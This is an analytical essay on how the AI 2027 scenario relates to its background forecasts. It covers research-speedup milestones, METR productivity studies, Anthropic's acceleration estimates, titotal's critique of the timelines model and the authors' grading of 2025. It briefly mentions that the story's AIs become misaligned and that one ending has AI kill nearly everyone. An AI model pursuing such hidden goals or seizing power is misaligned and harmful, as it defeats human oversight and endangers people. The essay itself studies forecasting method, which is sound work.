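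The best-supported launch is a rather dull one, in which a company offers an existing level of ability at a much lower price. Aschenbrenner notes that about a year after GPT-4's release, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched its performance at between 1/57 and 1/85 of the original price. The cost of solving half the problems on the MATH benchmark fell by a factor of nearly 1,000 in less than two years. A writer can therefore safely include a release like Agent-1-mini in almost any year, but still has to choose the company, month and name.

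The public's reaction is much harder to infer from compute. Aschenbrenner expects that fitting intermediate models into companies' routines will take so much work that many companies won't have finished when the drop-in remote worker arrives. A model from a record-breaking training run could therefore make little difference to most offices, while a modest successor that is easier to use could change them within months. He also cites an early experiment in which OpenAI used people's ratings to train a small model to follow instructions. The raters liked its answers as much as those of a model more than 100 times larger that hadn't had this training.

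## What does an AI research speedup imply for events inside an AI company?

A research speedup of 1.5 means an AI company makes as much progress on its algorithms in twelve months as it would otherwise make in eighteen. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain this speedup in early 2026.

The figure leaves out progress that comes from larger training runs, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about half of all current AI progress. If only the other half becomes 1.5 times as fast, the overall pace rises by a factor of

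0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25

and the company's models improve in a year by as much as they would otherwise have improved in fifteen months. Customers might not notice the difference.

The company can't measure the speedup directly, because it has no copy of itself working without AI to compare against. A manager in the story can announce that research is now 1.5 times as fast, but that figure would be someone's estimate.

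### From 5 to 2,000

Kokotajlo and Lifland assign speedups to four milestones. The last column of the table shows how long a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress would take at each speedup.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speedup | A year's progress takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the company's best coder on AI research, but works 30 times faster, with 30 copies for every human researcher | 5 | 10 weeks |
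| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the best researcher's whole job | 25 | 2 weeks |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the company's median | 250 | 35 hours |
| Artificial superintelligence | Has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every mental task | 2,000 | 4 hours |

To estimate the speedup, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI makes writing code about 100 times faster. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next, so most of the gain comes from using the chips better. The company can give all its chips to its most important team for a while (a factor of 1.5 to 3), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing on bugs and failed runs (1.2 to 2), and test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). They subtract up to 20% because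 copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The factors multiply to a median of 5.8, but Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5 and say it is just a guess.

A similar breakdown for the superhuman AI researcher gives 417, which they reject because it feels too high. They rely on small surveys instead. They first imagine that every researcher works 30 times faster with the same supply of chips, so that each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thinking. From an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, adjusted downwards, they estimate that this scarcity would cut the pace to 22% of what it could have been:

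30 × 0.22 ≈ 7

They triple this because there are also 30 times as many workers, multiply it by 2.5 because every copy is as good as the best human, and roughly halve it for lack of diversity, which gives 26. Another estimate, based on interviews with five current or former employees of AI companies, gives 24. Both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

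The figure of 250 comes from the same eight people. Their median answer was that a company full of top researchers would make progress 3.25 times as fast as one full of median researchers, counting only the researchers' judgement about which experiments to run. Two jumps of that size multiply to a factor of about 10. For superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate a further factor of about 18, which they reduce to 8 based on their own judgement.

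In the story, the speedup eventually reaches a million. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they put little effort into that number, since the story would go basically the same way if the speedup stopped at 1,000. The early values matter much more because they set the pace of the plot. They guess that people working without AI help would typically need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The same work takes about 0.3 years, or three and a half months, if the speedup climbs from 5 to 25 along the way. If both speedups were half as large, it would take about seven months, and the characters would have twice as long to notice that something was wrong.

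### Would the company rather fire its engineers?

*AI Futures Model* (2025), from Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI Futures Project, replaces the superhuman coder with a less demanding milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI meets it if a present-day AI company could code as fast with the AI and no human coders as with its human coders and no AI. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project described the milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

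Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes a similar milestone on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She calls it "parity", the point at which losing all the AI would slow a field down more than losing all the people. Another post on the blog (2026) applies this to the leading AI company, which at parity would be better off firing its whole technical staff than getting rid of its AI agents. Parity covers researchers as well as software engineers, so a company could have an Automated Coder and still not have reached it.

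These definitions might help a storyteller because they replace a level of ability with an event, the decision to fire people. But no company is likely to face this decision, since it can keep both its engineers and its AI. A reader of the group's forecasts objected that a company that gave up either one would probably fall behind its rivals and fail, so even imagining the outcome doesn't settle whether the company has reached the milestone. By the time it could comfortably do without its engineers, it would be well past the milestone. The AI Futures Project acknowledged the weakness but replied that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

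Cotra sees the same difficulty with "adequacy", the earlier point at which AI could make some progress on its own, however slowly. She thinks AI research may be near or even past that point, but nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it. A scene in which OpenBrain fires all its engineers would therefore mark a decision about money, staff or politics, not the month when AI became good enough, which could have been years earlier.

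Another reader suggested watching for the point when a company spends as much on AI for coding as on its engineers' salaries. This would work well in a story because a finance director could identify the date, although a cut in the price of AI could delay it without making the AI less capable.

A large speedup doesn't show that AI can work alone. Cotra points out that farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, meaning the machines speed up farming more than tenfold, but yields would still fall by 100% without people. A writer whose story has AI making research ten times as fast therefore needs a separate reason for AI to replace the researchers.

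The AI Futures Project nevertheless uses speedup to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes coding at leading companies twice as fast today, that a factor of 20 would correspond to the Automated Coder, and that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, the speedup minus 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The factor of 20 is a linking assumption that nobody can test in advance.

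### What coding can't speed up

Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time on coding, and AI makes coding five times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes

60 + 40/5 = 68 days

so research is 100/68 ≈ 1.47 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would still need 60 days, for a speedup of 1.67. Even the 20-fold faster coding of Kokotajlo's Automated Coder gives only 1.61. To reach the superhuman coder's speedup of 5 this way, coding would have to be instant and take up 80% of researchers' time to begin with.

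This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that it applies only if researchers keep doing the same things in the same proportions. Even if running experiments had always taken half of the research time and got no faster, an AI with excellent judgement could more than double the pace of research by choosing better experiments. They are right about the principle, but it applies less to the superhuman coder, which is defined by its skill at coding. The speedup of 5 for that milestone depends on the company reorganising its research around code that is quick to produce, and every factor in their calculation is a guess about how well that would go.

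When code takes less time to write, researchers have experiments ready sooner and then have to wait for chips to run them. A plausible scene at a speedup of 2 or 3 is therefore a quarrel over which team gets the chips that stops the losing team's work for a month. At the next milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the company to have the equivalent of 50,000 top researchers, each working at 30 times human speed, but research to be only 25 times as fast because chips are still scarce.

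### Trials and surveys

Only some coding experiments have found a speedup from AI. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time they needed by about 21%, a 1.27x speedup, though with a wide margin of error.

A METR trial the following year found the opposite. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, which is a speedup of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.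 Becker and colleagues caution that much of the slowdown may be specific to experts working on large projects they know well.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up trial in which ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both margins of error include no effect. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, even for pay. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% said they were holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is likely higher.

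In a later METR study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant used AI. They had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This speedup is relative to using an older AI, not to working without AI, and it comes from a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure.

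Surveys give higher numbers, but the results depend heavily on the question. METR (2026) asked people early in the year how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but people put the increase in the *value* of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts instead of one is working faster, but the nine extra charts may add little value.

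Anthropic's staff report the largest gains. According to the AI Futures Project, a group of heavy users gave a median speedup of 1.25 for a model released in September 2025, and respondents to a survey seven months later gave an average of 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the average at about 12 by October 2026 for people using the company's best internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considers this last figure very weak evidence because it comes from quick Slack polls and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's.

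If AI makes 55% of the research process 12 times faster, the remaining 45% becomes a bottleneck, and the whole process is only about twice as fast. A character could sincerely say that she gets twelve times as much done at a company where the pace of research has only doubled.

### "AI writes 80% of our code"

Companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes, and stories often use that figure. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software in May 2026. But in January, Fortune (2026) had reported a claim that AI wrote 100% of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI. AI's share presumably didn't fall between January and May, so the two Anthropic figures must measure different things.

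Even if everyone agreed on a figure of 80%, it would be consistent with very different speedups. The table again assumes that coding used to take 40% of research time.

| What happens when AI writes 80% of the code | Coding speedup | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and fixing it slows people down as much as in METR's first trial | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| People spend all the time they save on checking it | 1 | 1.00 |
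| Coding is five times faster, and nothing else changes | 5 | 1.47 |
| Coding is five times faster, and researchers use much more code | 5 | 1.90 |

The last row uses the Cobb–Douglas production function, a common formula in economics in which a cheaper input can partly replace the others. Here it gives 5^0.4 ≈ 1.90.

The amount of code is slightly more informative than AI's share of it. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers still needed the same amount of code for every result, research would be eight times as fast. Nobody claims that it is, so researchers must be using far more code per result, or AI's code must be longer than a person's. The economists' formula gives a speedup of 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3. METR's Thomas Kwa tried several models of this kind and found that all of them give more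 than 2, provided that AI's code is as good and as concise as the old code (Kwa 2026). He notes that some of his colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second human did.

Anthropic also estimates, using ratings by its own models, that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If people would otherwise have done that 26% themselves, and now spend all their time on the other 74%, the speedup would be about 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35. If supervision takes half the time they save, the speedup would be about 1.15. If Claude mostly leads projects that nobody would have bothered with, it could be close to 1.

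OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern" is even harder to convert into a speedup. OpenAI made the assessment itself, and it uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Suppose such a task used to take a researcher three days and now takes one day of supervision. If these tasks make up a fifth of all research, the speedup is 1.15, and if they make up three fifths, it is 1.67. The announcement is consistent with either figure. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, and a writer who uses that announcement as a plot point will also have to choose a speedup to go with it.

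### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about research as a whole is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

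Anthropic's own published estimates of the speedup had been below 2x. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, Anthropic estimated at least 1.5x in the report released with Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7x in the later report for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

The 1.9 is not yet an AI research speedup, because it compares Anthropic with its own past instead of with an Anthropic that has no AI. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. With the old pace as 1, AI then supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would be 1.18:

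1.9/1.18 ≈ 1.6

This still counts progress from larger training runs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so if compute supplied half of the old pace, it still supplies 0.5. Subtracting that from both numbers leaves the algorithms:

1.4/0.68 ≈ 2.1

One measurement therefore supports "1.9 times faster than last year", "1.6 times faster because of AI" and "a research speedup of 2.1". Only the last uses AI 2027's definition, and it depends on two rough guesses, the 80% and the half.

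There are good reasons to treat all three with caution. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving unusually fast on those. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Even so, METR had far better access than anyone else who has published an estimate, so its figure deserves more weight than a share of code or a poll on Slack.

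Work inside the company had changed less than a doubling might suggest. Employees told METR that research still advanced mainly through people using AI as an assistant, and that AI's independent contributions would likely grow soon. Cotra still thought that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Even if a speedup has no clear date, a storyteller can set a scene at the meeting where someone at the company has to decide whether it has crossed a threshold like this.

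The acceleration was also hard to see from outside. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump in the spring. In a story set at such a company, an outside analyst and a staff researcher could disagree about whether AI research had sped up, and neither would have to be lying or careless.

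## How closely did AI 2027 and similar stories follow their models?

Five background forecasts accompany AI 2027 on its website, covering computing power, the arrival of the superhuman coder, the speed of takeoff, the goals of AI systems, and security. The authors worked on the forecasts and the story together for months, rather than writing the story from finished forecasts. They chose the year 2027 when the model that now supports it was still very crude.

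### How the authors wrote it

The AI 2027 project began in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft with some help from Kokotajlo, who had the overall vision. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later and worked on every part of the story. Dean worked part-time, mostly on computing power and security.

The group's first attempt was a practice story. Kokotajlo has said that its takeoff came from a simplified version of Davidson's model, and that the group basically scrapped the story. The group seems to have started over more than once. *AI 2027* explains that after the authors reached an ending, they discarded that draft and wrote it again.

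The blogger Scott Alexander spent much less time on the project than the other authors, but he rewrote several drafts, including the last one, to make them more engaging. AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits him with "the fun parts of the text" and the others with the boring parts. Readers can't tell from the story whether a detail such as the 10,000 protesters came from Alexander or a forecaster.

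AI 2027 also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out the development of advanced AI. Each exercise starts in the story's April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. AI Futures Project chose that month because it is the last in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". From this starting point, most groups end up with superintelligence, but in some games China invades Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. The exercises probably helped the authors imagine how governments would react, which no takeoff model calculates.

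Kokotajlo later compared memories with Lifland and wrote an account of what each forecast had contributed. This table combines that account with what Lifland told AXRP.

| Background forecast | What the authors used it for |
|---|---|
| Computing power | They copied its figures into the story |
| Arrival of the superhuman coder | They checked that 2027 was plausible |
| Speed of takeoff | They chose the milestones, the research speedups and, to some extent, the spacing |
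| Goals of AI systems | They picked what the story's AIs want |
| Security | They confirmed that China could probably steal a model, and planned the cyberattacks |

The account is candid but based on memory. For instance, Kokotajlo and Lifland weren't sure whether an early version of the takeoff model had changed the speed of events a lot or hardly at all.

The forecast of AI goals influenced the plot more than most of the other forecasts, although it has no model that calculates a date. It began as a list of things an AI might want. The authors had no comparable forecast of whether a company would manage to give its AI the right goals. Lifland told AXRP that misalignment was the team's median view from the beginning, and that the authors worked out on a whiteboard what the AIs wanted at each stage. The ending in which AI kills nearly everyone therefore depends much more on the authors' judgement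 than on calculation.

For the hopeful ending, the AI 2027 team tried to describe a slowdown that would still work if making AI safe took more than two or three months. They learned by writing the story, rather than from a model, that they couldn't find a version that seemed politically realistic. In the published ending, OpenBrain therefore slows down only briefly and gets lucky.

### Why 2027?

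AI 2027 takes its year from Kokotajlo, whose median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027 when the project started. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all mental work. Lifland's median at the time was 2038. The team used Kokotajlo's date because they wanted the story to represent one person's view instead of a compromise between several, and the other authors found 2027 plausible enough.

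AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces what happened next:

| | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo changed his mind two months before publication, and he gave the group's own modelling as the main reason. The group considered moving the whole story back a year but decided it wasn't worth the extra work, since they thought it wouldn't change any of the story's implications. They disclosed his change of mind in the story's first footnote. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

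After the change, 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode. A forecast's mode can easily come before its median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 16% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028, and 48% in the following decades. The mode is 2027, since no other single year gets as much as 20%. The median is in 2028, when the running total goes from 36% to 52%. With these invented numbers, a story set in 2027 has a 20% chance of being set in the right year and a 64% chance of being too early.

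Lifland has defended using the mode. He thinks a story can use any date between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of a forecast, provided that the authors are open about it. There is also a good practical argument for it. Someone who plans a project step by step may arrive at four months but promise it in six to allow for problems. The four-month plan is easier for a colleague to follow and criticise, and a month-by-month story is more like that plan than the promise. But AI 2027 has the year in its title and the median in a footnote, which far fewer people will have read.

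Journalists did confuse the mode with the median. In January 2026, AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared the old mode with the output of a new model run on median settings. Several had also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although the website was using Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two and a half years since publication, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Measuring from the story's date instead makes the shift look a year longer.

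As with the date, the authors kept OpenBrain's clear lead partly because it was hard to change. They had given it that lead because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began. As publication approached, they could see several companies getting close to each other, but Lifland told AXRP that a change like that has "ripple effects throughout the whole scenario". He would expect several equal rivals to release their best models sooner, and power to be less concentrated. This mismatch is harder to spot than the one in the date, because no table of forecasts lists the number of leading companies.

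### The takeoff forecast, row by row

Kokotajlo and Lifland published the dates from their takeoff model beside the dates in the story, for the ending in which the race continues:

| Milestone | Model's median | 80% interval | Story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | None (assumed) | March 2027 | None |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 – March 2028 | August 2027 | Story 1 month later |
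| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 – 2034 | November 2027 | None |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 – after 2100 | December 2027 | Story 4 months earlier |

The first row is bound to agree, because the takeoff model starts from the story's date for the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates that date separately. Taking everything into account, Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, while three professional forecasters from FutureSearch arrived at 2033. The story's date of 2027 is therefore one to six years earlier than these estimates, although it lies within all of their 80% intervals.

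In the second row, getting from coder to researcher takes four months in the model and five in the story. The interval starts in March 2027 because Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. In that case, the story would not have needed the spring and summer to get from one to the other.

The third row matches to the month, but this shows only that the story uses the model's median. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people without AI help would need 19 years to make this step, with an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380 years. A November date is about as good a guess as any other in that range.

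The last row has the largest gap. For this step, the estimate for people working alone is 95 years. The research speedup starts at 250 and ends at 2,000, so the step takes

95/250 ≈ 0.38 years, or about 4.6 months, at the slowest pace

95/2,000 ≈ 0.05 years, or about 17 days, at the fastest

The story's single month requires an average speedup of about 1,100 times, which is consistent with the model. But the 80% interval for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million years, so almost any ending would have been consistent with it.

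All the dates in the table also assume that the company never gets more computing power for training. Lifland called this the model's key simplification. In the story and in Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's computing power keeps growing throughout 2027. More computing power should bring the later milestones forward, so the assumption may explain part of the four-month gap, but the table alone doesn't show how much.

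### The wrong curve

A side note in AI 2027 used a graph to explain its forecast that a superhuman coder would arrive in early 2027. The graph showed the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes four times out of five, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. The curve ran through METR's measurements and then rose steeply.

The time-horizon curve didn't come from the model. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal noticed that no version of the published code produced it. According to the caption, each doubling of the time horizon was 15% easier than the one before, but the model used 10%. The latest measurement, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was plotted at 30 minutes instead of 15, and the two earliest measurements were missing. Lifland confirmed that he had meant the curve only to give a rough sense of the forecast. He then plotted runs of the model that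 reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the curve didn't represent them. By then Alexander had called the curve "AI 2027's prediction" on his blog, and Kokotajlo had pointed out on Twitter that a new measurement fitted it, though he added that it was far too early to tell.

The mistake greatly affects how accurate the forecast appears. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, so progress that the curve predicted would take eight months took about twelve. Compared with a central run of the model, chosen from those that reach the superhuman coder in March 2027, it had grown 1.04 times as fast.

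Both figures are fair. The 1.04 is the better test of the model, but the 0.66 is the better test of what the authors told the public, because readers could see the curve from the first day, while the authors singled out the central run only after publication. The error also made the authors' forecast look worse than it was.

Even with the right curve, a time horizon is a poor guide to whether the story is on schedule, because the group's old and new models give very different horizons for the same story date. By the end of 2026, the central run of the old model reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. A run of the newer model, adjusted to match the story's speed, reaches about a year, roughly 17 times as long.

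### What titotal found in the model

The graph was a side issue for titotal, who mainly objected to the model that predicts the superhuman coder. Its simpler version starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, which at first doubles every 4.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic gave roughly equal chances to a future in which the doubling time stays the same and one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In the second case, the total time for any number of doublings can't exceed

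4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

After that, the time horizon is infinite. The limit doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start or how capable it needs to become. If each doubling took 15% less time than the one before, as stated in the graph's caption, the limit would be 30 months.

The choice between the two curves can matter more than what the forecasters think a superhuman coder must be able to do. Jurkovic thought that a time horizon of 1.5 months would be enough, and Lifland thought it would take ten years. These are the times needed to get there, counting 2,000 working hours a year and ignoring any help from AI:

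| Time horizon required | Doubling time stays the same | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of 80. This puts their dates more than two years apart with a constant doubling time, but only eight months apart with the accelerating curve. Another critic started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

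Lifland argues for an accelerating curve on the grounds that long tasks require many of the same skills. Someone who can manage a hundred-year project already has most of the skills for a 500-year one, while going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many new things. He also argues that if AI eventually beats the best humans at tasks of every length, its time horizon has to become infinite at some point. According to titotal, this doesn't justify the particular curve. He fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points, and they looked almost the same, yet one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of a few months. He is right that the data can't show which is correct. Lifland admitted to AXRP that he had chosen the 10% figure because it seemed "roughly reasonable", and that the original model treated it as certain.

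The more complicated version of the model starts with RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research skills. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past scores and projected that AI would reach the level of the best humans in 2026. But titotal discovered that the simulation never used this result. It used dates that each forecaster entered by hand. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland replied that the curve had informed these dates, and that forecasters should adjust a fitted curve when they know things it leaves out. That is a reasonable way to forecast, but a reader of the original description could easily have thought the dates came from the data.

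Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of the criticisms, promised corrections and paid titotal $500. They still thought their model was the best of its kind available and that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 after earlier feedback. The revision moved his median arrival date for a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 in the simple version and from 2028 to 2030 in the other, but left a roughly 25–40% chance of arrival by the end of 2027.

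The group later found a further mistake, in how the model estimates the research speedup on the way to the superhuman coder. In an example from Lifland and Jurkovic, the speedup is 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. Halfway there, it should have been

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1) ≈ 1.87

but the code calculated

1.1 × √(8.5/1.1) ≈ 3.06

The mistake made research in the model go too fast and put the median date for the superhuman coder about nine months too early. It also explains why AI seemed to slow research to 0.6 times its normal pace when titotal ran the model backwards to 2022, a result that had puzzled him. The faulty formula can give values below 1, unlike the correct one.

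Lifland told AXRP that the old model also failed to account for discoveries getting harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. It assumed that doubling the research speedup doubles the rate of progress. The newer model accounts for the growing difficulty, which is one reason its dates are later.

None of these corrections changed the story. AI 2027 kept its date when the original model put the superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and again when the revised model gave 2029 or 2030.

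### Did the models generate the story?

Oliver Habryka, whose organisation built the AI 2027 website, said the forecast for the superhuman coder had only vaguely informed the story. He compared it to a quick estimate that a blogger makes mid-post to check that an idea isn't completely crazy. In his view, the authors started from broad arguments that AI might soon matter enormously, wrote down what seemed to follow, and used the models to make sure that nothing clashed with known trends. He was speaking for himself and thought some of the authors might disagree.

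Another participant in the discussion went further and claimed that the models hadn't generated the story in any meaningful sense. Kokotajlo rejected this. He called Habryka's description "somewhat accurate" but thought it understated the models' role. He said that he and his coauthors would have rewritten the story if the forecast had made 2027 look implausible.

The dispute is easier to settle one forecast at a time. The compute forecast generated the figures for chips and training runs, apart from errors like the one by a factor of a thousand. The takeoff forecast supplied the milestones and speedups, which give the story's 2027 much of its structure. Habryka is closer to the truth about the date. The timelines model could have ruled out 2027, but the choice of year didn't come from it. It was also a weak check, because Lifland's 80% interval from the simple version in April 2025 ran from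 2025 to 2039, so a story set in almost any of the next fourteen years would have fit.

The models did change the authors' own forecasts, though. Lifland's median moved from 2035 to 2032 in 2024, partly because early versions gave earlier dates than he expected. The modelling also made Kokotajlo's median a year later, but he didn't change the date in the story.

One of Lifland's critics explained that a simple trend leading to 2027 is evidence in its own right, whereas readers of a forecast from a flexible model, adjusted until the result feels right, mainly learn what well-informed people believe. Those beliefs are still worth knowing, but titotal's critique weakens the forecast much less for readers who already relied on the forecasters' judgement than for those who thought the calculation stood by itself. Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned the model somewhat towards his own beliefs,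 although he had tried not to. He hesitated to add a warning because he feared that readers would then dismiss the whole forecast. Since December 2025, both the timelines and the takeoff forecasts have included a notice that they rely "substantially on intuitive judgment".

### Scenarios that use numbers differently

Other groups avoid some of these problems by relying less on numbers. The UK Government Office for Science built its 2026 scenarios from six uncertainties about the future of AI. With this method, writers choose an outcome for each uncertainty and then describe a world that fits all of them. Even if each uncertainty had only two possible outcomes, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so the writers would still have to pick a few. Numbers can make the chosen worlds more concrete, but a model doesn't generate them, and there is no central date that a story could depart from.

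The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also wrote a set of scenarios instead of a single main story. With a set, writers can vary the assumed speed of AI progress from story to story. Readers are less likely to mistake one date for the group's forecast, but they also get less help deciding which story to take most seriously.

The AI Futures Project's own *AI 2040: Plan A* depicts what its authors think people should do, whereas AI 2027 was an attempt to predict what would happen. The events in *Plan A* can differ from their forecasts without being mistakes, because a forecast has to include the possibility that governments ignore good advice. The numbers in *Plan A* are there to show whether the plan would work if people followed it.

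That may be harder than predicting a date. Before the plan came out, Lifland told AXRP that the group might use a simple model of alignment for its next scenario. The chance of giving AI the right goals would depend on how well a company's leaders make decisions and on how much computing power the company uses on the problem, compared with what it would use to make AI more capable at full speed. He doubted that even a more elaborate version would be much use until someone can estimate which goals a given kind of training produces.

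## How often have narrated events come apart from the numbers?

Nobody appears to have counted how often events in stories about AI drift from the numbers behind them. The closest substitute is to grade an old story or a list of forecasts by marking each claim right or wrong. That doesn't quite measure drift. If neither the growth rate nor the layoffs in a story occur, the forecast was wrong, but the events still match the numbers. To measure drift, a researcher would have to grade each event together with the number behind it and count how often one came true without the other.

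AI 2027 comes closest to allowing this, because its authors graded the numbers and the events separately.

### The authors' grades for 2025

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared 2025 with the story's account of it. For each quantitative prediction, it estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the story, so that 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. The value of the leading AI company makes a simple example. In the story, it reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months. A rough estimate of the pace is therefore

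2.5/6 ≈ 0.4

The group judged that most of its qualitative predictions about the events of 2025 were on pace. Across all its quantitative predictions, it put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The numbers didn't all miss in the same direction:

| Prediction | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
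| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| AI research speedup | Rising during 2025 | Well behind |
| Computing power | Rising fast | Mostly on pace |

The research speedup got a low grade mostly because the story's starting value was too high. METR's first productivity trial, which came out after the story, led the AI Futures Project to lower its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. By its new estimates, the speedup at the end of 2025 was only about where the story had assumed it was at the beginning of the year. In reply to a reader, the project said that AI's help had grown significantly over the year and that the grade was arguably too harsh.

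The only doubtful part of the compute forecast is the largest training run. The group's best guess is that no company had yet done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out about five weeks before the story. The group could easily be wrong, because companies disclose so little about their training runs.

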